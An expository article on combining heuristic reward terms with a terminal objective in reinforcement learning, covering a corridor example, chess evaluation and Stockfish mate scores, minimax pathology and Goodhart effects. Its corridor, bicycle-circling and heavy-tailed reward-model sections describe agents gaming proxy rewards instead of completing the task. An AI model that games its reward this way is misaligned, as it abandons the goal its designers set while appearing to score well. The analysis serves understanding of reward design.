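# Combining heuristic reward terms with a terminal objective in learned agents

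## The terminal objective and the terms that stand in for it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The terminal objective is what its designer ultimately wants, such as a won game of chess or a robot at its destination. The task reward is the signal that expresses this objective. It often arrives only once, at the end, and only if the agent succeeds. Designers therefore add heuristic terms that arrive sooner and roughly track progress, such as a small reward for each captured piece or each metre covered. These terms can determine whether the agent learns anything. They also change which behaviour collects the most reward, and a term of the wrong size can let the agent collect more by never finishing the task.

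### States, actions and returns

At each moment the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as the position on a chessboard or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state, which may involve chance. An episode is one run from the start to a final state, and the return is the sum of the rewards during that run.

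Most work discounts later rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that comes three steps later counts for 0.729. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode might never end. It also sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives a rule of thumb of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

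The two kinds of reward get separate totals. Write r for the task reward, h for the heuristic term, and E for the average over chance. Then a policy π has two expected returns:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

H(π) = E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …]

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) uses this notation and describes the most common way of combining J and H, which is to train the agent on J + λH, where the weight λ sets how much the heuristic term counts. J remains the measure of success whatever the agent trains on.

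### Why the task reward alone often fails

Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, observes that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in finance. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) notes that for robots and other agents that must reach a goal, a sparse reward is often straightforward to design but often hard to learn from in a practical amount of time.

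An agent rewarded only for success has to succeed by chance before it can learn from the reward. If a task needs one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random finds that sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this problem in a hunting task where the only reward is for eating the food. If the starting policy picks every action equally often, roughly one action in |A| brings the agent closer, where |A| is the number of actions available. The amount of exploration needed grows as a power of |A|, and the exponent rises with the length of the task.

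Rare successes also make the reward signal noisy, a problem central to Lee and colleagues' case for heuristics. If one policy succeeds on average once in 1,000 episodes and another succeeds twice, the second is twice as good. But an agent that tries each for 100 episodes has about a 74 percent chance of seeing only zeros from both, which leaves it no way to tell which is better. Even when the agent does succeed, it cannot tell from a single reward at the end which earlier actions led to the success.

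Penalizing the agent for each step does not solve this problem. In mountain car, a standard benchmark, the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the top. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) ends each attempt after 2,000 steps. Without discounting, every failed attempt scores −2,000, however close the car came to the top.

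A heuristic term shortens the wait for useful feedback. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite earlier work that measures the difficulty of learning by the "reward horizon", the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. That work attributes the benefit of added rewards to a shorter horizon. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) notes that theoretical results treat dedicated exploration strategies as essential, yet much practical work does without them. It argues that prior knowledge, supplied as added rewards, partly replaces those strategies. An algorithm may need too much experience in practice even if the amount grows only polynomially with the number of states. The paper proves that added rewards can reduce this amount, and that the reduction depends on their quality.

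There are other remedies besides heuristic terms. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* changes the environment instead of the reward, and in its experiments this made a random agent reach its first reward much sooner. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the sparse reward to avoid the hazards of reward design, and tries to predict from the initial policy's performance whether the agent can learn the task from scratch. If the prediction is favourable, the case for a heuristic term is much weaker.

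A heuristic term can hold an agent back because it encodes the designer's beliefs about how to do the task. Roy points out that a designer who writes a task reward only needs to be able to rate solutions, not find them, so the agent can surpass its designer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A reward for walking like a human may help it to get moving, but may then keep it from discovering a faster gait that looks nothing like ours. In mountain car, the goal is to the right, but the engine is too weak for a direct climb, so the car has to back away to the left first to gain speed. A reward for being further to the right discourages that move.

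### An estimate or a payment

The phrase "heuristic term" covers two uses of the same information, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A heuristic can be an estimate of the terminal objective. A chess program that searches a few moves ahead has to judge positions in which nobody has won yet, and it may do so by counting material: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, and nine for the queen. If the search reaches checkmate, the program uses that result instead of the material count.

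A heuristic can also be added to the reward. Suppose a chess-playing agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.25 for every point of material it captures. Capturing a queen, worth nine points, adds 2.25, which is more than the difference of 2 between winning and losing. Ignoring discounting and all other captures, the agent therefore gets more reward by taking the queen and losing than by leaving it and winning. More training doesn't correct this, because the reward for captures is part of what the agent maximises.

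A program that uses a heuristic to estimate the terminal objective can lose a game because the estimate is wrong, but better information reduces that error. An agent that is rewarded for the heuristic itself may know exactly what leads to a win and still have no reason to pursue it.

### A corridor in which the bonus beats the goal

In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Going straight to cell 4 takes four steps, so the reward is discounted three times and J = 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the highest value any policy can achieve.

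Now the designer adds a bonus b for each step to the right, to encourage progress. An agent that goes straight collects the bonus four times and then the goal:

b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = 3.439b + 0.729

There is another way to earn the bonus. The agent can walk to cell 3, step back to cell 2, return to cell 3, and repeat this for ever. It collects b on its first three steps and then on every second step:

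b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + b(0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + …) = 2.71b + 0.6561b/0.19 ≈ 6.163b

The two returns are equal at b = 0.729/2.724 ≈ 0.268. Above that value the agent does best by never finishing.

| Bonus b | Return for going straight | Return for stepping back and forth | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.073 | 0.616 | finishing |
| 0.2 | 1.417 | 1.233 | finishing |
| 0.3 | 1.761 | 1.849 | never finishing |
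| 1.0 | 4.168 | 6.163 | never finishing |

At b = 0.3, the agent gains only 0.088 in total return by staying in the corridor, but J falls from 0.729 to zero. The size of the gain in total return does not indicate how much J falls. The optimal policy's J drops by the full 0.729 as soon as b rises above the threshold.

A bonus of b = 0.1 is safe at γ = 0.9, but the threshold depends on the discount factor. From cell 3, the agent can finish for 1 + b or step back and forth forever, which is worth γb/(1 − γ²). For any γ above about 0.618, stepping back and forth is worth more when b exceeds (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1). Below that γ, the agent discounts the future so heavily that no bonus of this kind can keep it from the goal. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.021, so a designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and leaves b at 0.1 gets an agent that never finishes. The length of the corridor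 doesn't affect the threshold.

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a general scaling problem in which a useful heuristic may have no effect if its factor is too small and may dominate the original reward if its factor is too large. In the corridor, the designer can calculate the upper limit with two lines of algebra, but in a realistic task the designer rarely knows enough about the environment to do this and has to find the weight by trial, which requires further training runs.

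The same hint works quite differently as an estimate. Drop the bonus, and give the agent starting guesses of the return still to come: 0.2 from cell 0, 0.4 from cell 1, 0.6 from cell 2 and 0.8 from cell 3. An agent that heads for higher guesses walks to cell 3 at once, and one exploratory step from there finds the goal. A standard learning rule, which Roy sets out in two versions, then moves each guess part of the way towards a target:

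new guess = old guess + α(target − old guess)

In the Monte Carlo version, the target is the return the agent collected from that point to the end of the episode. In the temporal-difference version, it is the next reward plus γ times the guess for the next state. For the last step, from cell 3, both targets are exactly 1. With α = 0.5, a guess of 0.8 becomes 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.975. A bad starting guess of 5 would become 3, then 2, then 1.5, and continue towards 1. The correction also spreads backwards, since the guess for cell 2 moves towards 0.9 times the guess for cell 3. A bonus of 0.3, by contrast, still adds 0.3 to the reward on the thousandth visit.

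This self-correction depends on exploration. The proofs that temporal-difference estimates converge assume that the agent keeps visiting every state. If a guess is so pessimistic that the agent avoids the goal, the agent never observes the real result that would correct it. Estimates can therefore mislead too, but the remedy is more exploration, which does not fix an excessive bonus.

### Three meanings of "subordinate"

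Designers who add a heuristic term usually want it to be subordinate to the terminal objective. That word has at least three exact meanings.

A reward term is policy-invariant if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that potential-based shaping is the only family of added rewards with this property in every environment. Any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. In the corridor, for example, such knowledge lets the designer work out that a bonus of 0.1 preserves the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. Invariance also concerns only optimal policies. An agent that stops training early may be far from optimal, and Lee and colleagues object for this reason that invariance does not guarantee better task performance in practice.

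Tie-breaking uses the heuristic term to choose among policies that are optimal for the task. This is the idea behind strict priority. If a robot has two equally short routes and one has a smoother floor, a term for smoothness may select that route. Policy invariance would rule this out, because both routes would have to stay optimal. Tie-breaking does not reduce J, but which policies tie depends on how the designer wrote the task reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy in the corridor that eventually reaches cell 4 scores exactly 1. A tie-breaking bonus for steps to the right would then favour an agent that wanders back and forth before it finishes, because each extra step to the right adds to the bonus.

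A performance floor requires J(π) ≥ c for some stated level c, and lets the heuristic term influence the choice among policies that meet it. This is the only one of the three that permits a real loss in J. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.3 in the corridor, the agent may step back from cell 3 once before it finishes, which lowers J from 0.729 to 0.590 and raises the combined return from 1.761 to 1.777. A second detour would lower J to 0.478, below the floor. The level c can also be the performance of another policy, but the guarantee is then only as good as that policy. Lee and colleagues use the policy that maximises the heuristic term alone, assuming that a well-designed heuristic already leads to decent task performance. That assumption fails in the corridor, where an agent rewarded only with the bonus never reaches cell 4. Its J is zero, so every policy meets the floor.

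## Evaluation functions in game search: estimates that give way to the real result

Programs that play chess and similar games show most clearly how a heuristic works as an estimate. The terminal objective is the result of the game, and a program could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to its end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that this is infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possible lines, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

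Programs therefore stop after some number of moves and apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* explains that a program that could see to the end of every line would need only three values, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, and would need to look only one move ahead.

### Minimax with a cut-off

Minimax carries scores from the end of a search back to the current position. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the program stops searching there. It scores positions in pawns from White's side, so +9 means White is ahead by a queen. If the game is over, the program uses the real result: 0 for a draw, 200 if White has given checkmate and −200 if Black has.

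| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 (estimate) | +1 (estimate) | +1 |
| B | +12 (estimate) | 0 (drawn game) | 0 |
| C | +15 (estimate) | −200 (Black gives mate) | −200 |

The program works backwards from Black's replies. It scores each move as the minimum of its row, assuming Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, and then plays the move with the highest of these minimums, which is A. Averaging the scores of the two replies would favour B, but White gets the +12 only if Black overlooks the draw.

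If the program searches further along A and finds that White can force mate after Black's second reply, it replaces that reply's estimate of +1 with 200. Black's best reply is now the first one, so A is worth +9, and the old estimate has no effect on that value.

### Shannon's evaluation

If Δ stands for White's count minus Black's, the formula that Shannon offered as an illustration is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

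K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

Chess ends before anyone captures a king, so the first term is an artificial way to include checkmate in the same sum as the other terms. Shannon says that any number greater than the maximum of all the other terms could replace 200. The value 200 meets this condition, since nine queens (eight of them promoted pawns) and a full set of rooks, bishops and knights total 103 points, and mobility and pawn structure add far less than the remaining 97. Strictly, the condition is slightly too weak, because a player may give mate while far behind in material. The king's weight must therefore exceed the largest possible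 difference between the scores of two positions, which can be twice the maximum of the other terms. In practice 200 is ample, because the scores of positions within a search of a few moves never come close to differing by that much.

A more practical flaw is that the formula adds the king's value to the material count instead of replacing the count with it. If White can either mate at once or take an undefended queen first and mate afterwards, the second line scores nine points more, so the program takes the queen.

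### Keeping a forced mate above every estimate

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine far stronger than any human player, replaces the estimate altogether. In its 2026 code a forced mate is worth 32,000 minus the number of plies until it happens, where a ply is one move by one player. The code reserves the top and bottom of the scale for known results:

| Score for the player to move | Meaning |
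|---|---|
| 31,754 to 32,000 | this player can force mate |
| 31,507 to 31,753 | this player wins according to a tablebase |
| −31,506 to 31,506 | heuristic estimates, with draws at about 0 |
| −31,753 to −31,507 | this player loses according to a tablebase |
| −32,000 to −31,754 | the opponent can force mate |

A tablebase is a file with the exact result of every endgame position that has few enough pieces. The engine's search code limits every estimate to the middle range. Material alone would never exceed that range, since a pawn is worth 208 and a queen 2,538, and the 103-point army above totals 28,606. But Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, whose output a designer can't bound by adding up piece values, so the explicit limit is safer.

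Suppose one move wins the opponent's queen for nothing and another forces mate in three. In an otherwise level position, the queen is worth roughly 2,500. Mate in three takes five plies, three by the engine and two by its opponent, and scores 31,995. The engine chooses the mate, and would do so however much the queen was worth, because the limit applies to the whole estimate.

Without the deduction for distance, an engine may never finish a won game. If every forced mate scores 32,000, a move that starts a mate in three scores the same as a waiting move that still leaves the engine a mate in three. If the waiting move comes first in the list, the engine plays it, and on its next turn it may face the same tie and wait again, even though each search correctly finds a forced win. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the delay can turn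 a won game into a draw.

With the deduction, the immediate mate scores 31,995 and the waiting move scores 31,993. After the first mating move and the reply, the mate is at most three plies away and scores at least 31,997. A turn later it scores 31,999. As long as each search is deep enough to find the mate again, the game ends within the original five plies. The losing side scores −32,000 plus the number of plies to mate, so it picks the moves that delay mate the longest.

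The one-point deduction per ply favors faster mates, much as a discount factor favors earlier rewards, but unlike a discount factor it cannot make the engine give up a win. The engine never searches beyond 246 plies, so the deduction is too small to push a mate score into the range below. It therefore affects only the choice among forced mates. Tablebase wins are scored in a similar way and displayed as just under 200.00 pawns. A score of 199.50 means that the engine can force a won tablebase position in 50 plies. If the game has already reached a tablebase position, Stockfish first keeps only the moves that preserve the result and then searches among those.

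This arrangement depends on the code defining its score ranges correctly. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200215-1410* (2020) records a correction to the engine's code, where a constant meant to mark the lowest mate score actually marked the lowest tablebase win. The same correction fixed a related mistake that could end a search for mate too early.

Draws lack this protection because a certain draw scores about zero, in the middle of the heuristic range (the code returns −1 or +1 to keep the search from missing repetitions). An engine will therefore choose a line estimated at +50 over a draw it could force, and it may lose if the estimate is wrong. Here an estimate outranks a known result, but the gamble is usually sensible because an engine that took every available draw would rarely win.

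The reserved range also cannot help with a mate that the search has not found. Engines skip moves that seem unpromising so that they can look further ahead. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine searches an average of about 1.5 moves per ply at depth 50, out of the 20 to 40 available, and therefore misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

### The horizon effect

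In 1973, Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, described how a program can delay a bad outcome until it falls beyond the point where its search stops. He called this the horizon effect.

Suppose a program playing White searches four plies and has a trapped bishop that Black needs two moves to win. If White plays a quiet move, Black attacks the bishop on ply 2 and captures it on ply 4. The search includes the capture, so the program scores the line at −3. If White instead advances a pawn with a threat, Black has to capture the pawn on ply 2. Black then attacks the bishop on ply 4, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board. The program scores this line at −1, so it gives up the pawn.

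On the next turn the bishop is still trapped. Sacrificing another pawn scores −2 and a quiet move scores −4, so the program gives up a second pawn. When White runs out of threats, it loses the bishop anyway and is down five points, instead of the three it would have lost with a quiet move at the start. The evaluation counted the material correctly in each final position, but the program selected positions in which the count was about to change.

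Shannon described part of the problem in 1950. In the middle of an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead until Black recaptures, so a material count then is meaningless. He proposed evaluating only quiescent positions, in which no such exchange is pending. Roughly, he considered a position unsettled if any piece was attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defended it, or if a check was available. The program would search at least two moves deep and continue along unsettled lines to a maximum of about ten.

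Current engines do something similar. When Stockfish's main search reaches depth zero, it passes the position to a quiescence search, which mostly follows captures until the position settles. This handles the exchange of queens, but it may not account for the loss of the bishop, because a quiescence search usually lets the player to move decline all captures and accept the current estimate. In the example, White is to move after ply 4, so the estimate stays at −1 even though the bishop is trapped. Searching further along forcing lines helps in such cases, but the search must still stop somewhere.

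### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Chess programmers routinely find that deeper search leads to better decisions, and Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, describe this observation as the guide for most research on game search. But deeper search is not guaranteed to help. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed game trees in which it leads to worse choices, which researchers call minimax pathology.

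A small model reproduces it. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won unless both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If each position is won with probability p, independently of the others at its level, then the proportion of won positions stays the same from level to level when p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618.

The program's estimates are sometimes wrong. Let a be the chance that a lost position looks won, and b the chance that a won position looks lost. If the program searches one ply deeper and backs up the estimates by minimax, the chances become:

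a′ = 1 − (1 − b)²

b′ = 2(1 − p)·a(1 − b) + (2p − 1)·a²

The first equation covers lost positions, where both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A lost position looks won if either of those next positions looks lost for the opponent. The second equation covers won positions, which look lost only if both next positions look won for the opponent. It averages over the cases where the player has one good move or two.

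Suppose a program has one winning and one losing move, picks the one that looks better, and tosses a coin if they look the same. The chance of picking the losing move is (a + b)/2. With a = b = 0.1, this is 10 percent if the program applies the estimate directly to the two resulting positions, 14.0 percent if it searches two plies further, 19.0 percent for four and 24.8 percent for six. Minimax picks extremes, so a single wrong estimate can change the value of a position, and a deeper search uses more estimates that might be wrong.

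The model leaves out several features of real games that make deeper search more reliable. The most important is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead is usually winning after most sensible moves, so one bad estimate among many good ones does less harm. Nau found the pathology in games whose final values were independent of each other, but not in games where the value builds up gradually along the path. Pearl pointed to another feature, which is that games can end early. A checkmate inside the search tree has an exact value, and a deeper search finds more checkmates.

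Estimates may also improve as the game nears its end. In the model, small errors grow by a factor of about 1.24 per ply, so an evaluation that made about a fifth fewer errors with each further ply would offset this growth. Chess has all these features to some degree, which probably explains why its programmers see steady gains from depth. A designer who applies minimax to a new problem can't assume the same gains.

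### Fitting the estimate to results

Shannon took his weights from chess maxims, but he also suggested that a second program could vary them, play games, and keep the values that won most often. This tunes the estimate directly to the terminal objective, but it is slow because each game yields only one result. Most later methods get more information from each game.

In 1986, Jens Christensen and Richard Korf proposed that a good heuristic determines the outcome of a search and stays constant along a solution path. It should stay constant because playing the best move doesn't change a position's minimax value. In the table above, the current position, move A and Black's second reply all have the value +1. If a program's estimate changes from +3 to −1 along a line of best play for both sides, at least one of the estimates was wrong, and the program can adjust its weights without a teacher.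 Christensen and Korf used this idea to learn the relative values of the chess pieces automatically.

Constancy alone is not enough, since a function that scores every position as zero is perfectly constant but useless. Arthur Samuel faced this problem in the checkers program he wrote at IBM in the 1950s. As Gomboc and colleagues describe it, he tuned the weights so that the scores of earlier positions came closer to the scores of later ones, but he fixed the weight on piece advantage in advance. A large fixed weight makes it harder for the evaluation to collapse into a constant, although the other weights could in principle still cancel it. It also tied the score the program learned to predict to piece advantage, which stood in for winning. If piece advantage was a poor guide in some kind of position, the program had no direct way to detect that.

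Temporal-difference learning can remove this weakness by using the actual result as the last target. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way and reached strong amateur level after 300,000 games against itself. TDLeaf, a method by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, adapts the idea to minimax. The score of a searched position is really the estimate of one position at the end of the best line, the leaf, so TDLeaf adjusts the evaluation there. Write ℓₜ for the leaf that the search finds at turn t, and dₜ = f(ℓₜ₊₁) − f(ℓₜ) for the change in its score by the next turn, with the real result in place of the last score. Each turn then changes the weights by

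α · ∇f(ℓₜ) · (dₜ + k·dₜ₊₁ + k²·dₜ₊₂ + …)

Here α is the step size, ∇f(ℓₜ) lists how sensitive the score is to each weight, and k is a number between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the changes add up to the final result minus the current score, as in the Monte Carlo rule for the corridor. At k = 0 each score moves only towards the next one.

The chess program KnightCap, which used TDLeaf, improved from beginner to strong master while playing people online. Its developers gave part of the credit to the sensible piece values it started with, and part to opponents who became stronger as it did. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that learning from game results alone would have been enough.

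Other programmers fitted their evaluations to expert play. The team behind Deep Thought, predecessor of the engine Deep Blue, tuned theirs on the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that agreeing with grandmasters more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better. Comparing an evaluation with expert games still helped to find particular faults. Tesauro used such a comparison to show that Deep Blue's 1996 evaluation gave too little weight to king safety, and the team raised those weights before the 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov.

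An evaluation function can also estimate the result itself. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, scored a position by its expected outcome if both sides played at random from there. In large games they estimated this from a sample of random games played to the end, and the resulting play was reasonable. The method needs no list of features, but random players miss obvious replies, so it can overrate a position that a single good reply would refute.

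AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2016, combined a learned estimate with the result of a simulated game. A neural network called the value network predicted the winner from the position, and a fast policy played the game out from there to the end, which gave a real result under imperfect play. AlphaGo averaged the two with equal weight, and this mixture won at least 95 percent of its games against the variants that used other weightings. The two evaluations plausibly make different mistakes. Both estimate who wins, so averaging them doesn't introduce a second objective.

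In Stockfish, a pawn of advantage no longer measures material. The engine's current documentation defines an advantage of 1.0 as a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine at a set time limit.

### Order and size

Minimax uses scores only to determine which of two positions is better. Gomboc and colleagues conclude from this that chess evaluations are ordinal, meaning that only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. If a programmer cubes every score in the table above, so that +9 becomes 729 and −200 becomes −8,000,000, the program still plays A.

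They therefore measure an evaluation by how often it orders pairs of positions the same way as a better judge. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In their worked example, 14 positions form 91 pairs, of which 51 agree, 25 disagree and the rest involve ties, so τ = 26/91 ≈ 0.29. Gomboc and colleagues then adjusted eleven features of an existing chess program to raise τ against human assessments. The resulting weights played about as well as the hand-tuned ones. This suggests that matching the order of positions is enough for tuning, though it doesn't show that this works better than matching the size of the scores.

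Gomboc and colleagues qualify their own argument by noting that the gaps between scores do matter in practice, because engines add and subtract terms inside the evaluation and skip lines that score too far below the best one so far. But they say that programmers set those thresholds by experiment, which partly compensates, and that gaps are nearly meaningful anyway within about two pawns of equality, where most games are decided.

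Averaging scores also requires the gaps between them to be meaningful. A position that leads to 0 or 9 with equal chance averages 4.5, which beats a certain 4. Taking square roots of the scores preserves their order, but the average becomes 1.5 and the certain score becomes 2, so the preference reverses. AlphaGo could safely average its two numbers because both were predictions of the same result on the same scale.

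The values of a heuristic reward are even more constrained, because the agent adds them up over time. In the corridor, a larger bonus kept the agent from finishing even though it didn't change the order of the steps.

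## Why a proxy comes apart from the objective when it is optimised

Training an agent on a proxy for the terminal objective can go wrong in two ways. The proxy's gains may overstate the real gains, which a designer can correct for by discounting the score. More seriously, the terminal objective may fall as the proxy improves, so that further training does harm. People call both problems Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

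### The best score overstates the gain

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the sum of the policy's true value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. True value and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the chosen policy's true value averages about 1.77. If the designer could select on true value directly, it would average about 2.51.

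| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With more candidates, the proxy overstates the winner's value by more, but the winner's true value also rises, so more selection still helps. A more accurate proxy helps too. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the true value makes up 80 percent of the winning score, and the winner among 100 candidates has a true value of about 2.24.

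This result depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In the example here, the true value is still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The table gives the average true value of the candidates whose proxy score passes a threshold.

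| Proxy score above | True value with normal error | True value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |

With normal errors, the most likely way to score 10 is a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. With heavy-tailed errors, a single error of 10 is far more likely than a true value of 5, so the candidates that pass tend to have large errors and nearly ordinary true values. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the threshold rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass returns to that of an unselected candidate, provided the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They also prove that if the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently light, the average true value grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

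In this model, selection can lose its earlier gains but can't do worse than picking at random, because a higher true value always makes it easier to pass the threshold when the error is independent of that value. The objective can fall below its starting level only if raising the proxy score lowers the objective.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in language-model training. Developers often subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which measures how far the probabilities of its outputs have moved. If a policy produces outputs scoring near t with probability c/t, they add about c to its average score, however large t is. When scores are heavy-tailed, the original policy already produces such outputs often enough that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, however large c is. A policy can therefore get an enormous proxy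 reward with only a small KL divergence from the original, without becoming more useful.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this danger in two open reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search found strings with unusually high scores, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very large for so small a gain. These results are reassuring about rare, extreme scores, but less informative about errors that depend on the true value, which Kwa and colleagues consider likely in practice.

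In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect. A "regressional" effect arises because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error in that score. An "extremal" effect arises when the proxy tracks the objective over the ordinary range but not at the extremes that an optimiser reaches. A "causal" effect arises when the proxy is correlated with the objective but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not improve the objective. An "adversarial" effect requires another agent with its own aims, such as a chess player who knows that a program counts material and offers a pawn as bait.

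### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete proxy must eventually harm the terminal objective. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The designer cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The proxy includes only some of them, and increases with each one it includes.
- All the attributes compete for a shared resource.
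- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall very low.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- The optimiser pushes the proxy as far as it can go.

Under these conditions, the designer's utility eventually falls below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. To see why, suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which could then raise the proxy, so the state was not the best one for the proxy.

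One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

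| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first both the proxy and utility rise, because the system has been neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, utility falls. The final 1 percent increase in the proxy lowers utility by nearly 2 points, because it requires cutting diversity and well-being to zero.

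The conclusion changes if an assumption fails. If diversity and revenue draw on separate resources, cutting diversity frees nothing for revenue, so the optimiser gains nothing by doing it. If diversity and well-being can't go below 4, utility ends at about 19.7, well above where it started. The conclusion also depends on the trade-offs getting worse as they continue. Suppose utility is twice revenue plus diversity, and the two must sum to at most 10. Each unit moved from diversity to revenue then adds 1 to utility, however far the optimiser goes, so optimising a proxy that counts only revenue doesn't lower utility.

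The designer can also change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much utility each attribute adds per unit of the resource, which in the example starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity. Optimising a proxy made of the attributes with the highest values improves utility at first, and the designer can update the proxy or stop when the values become equal, which here happens when both attributes are at 5. This assumes that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, it is safe only when switched off. The designer can instead hold every omitted attribute constant, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are gains in utility, but this requires knowing what the proxy omits.

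### When the proxy pays for the means

The proxy in that model rewards things the designer values, but a heuristic term often rewards something that matters only because it leads to the objective, such as moving closer to a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, which could earn it unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

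If the agent earns one point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses none for moving away, each lap of a circle 10 metres across earns about 10 points. A hundred laps then earn about as much as riding straight to a goal a kilometre away. This is the same loop as in the corridor example, but this agent had to learn to balance first.

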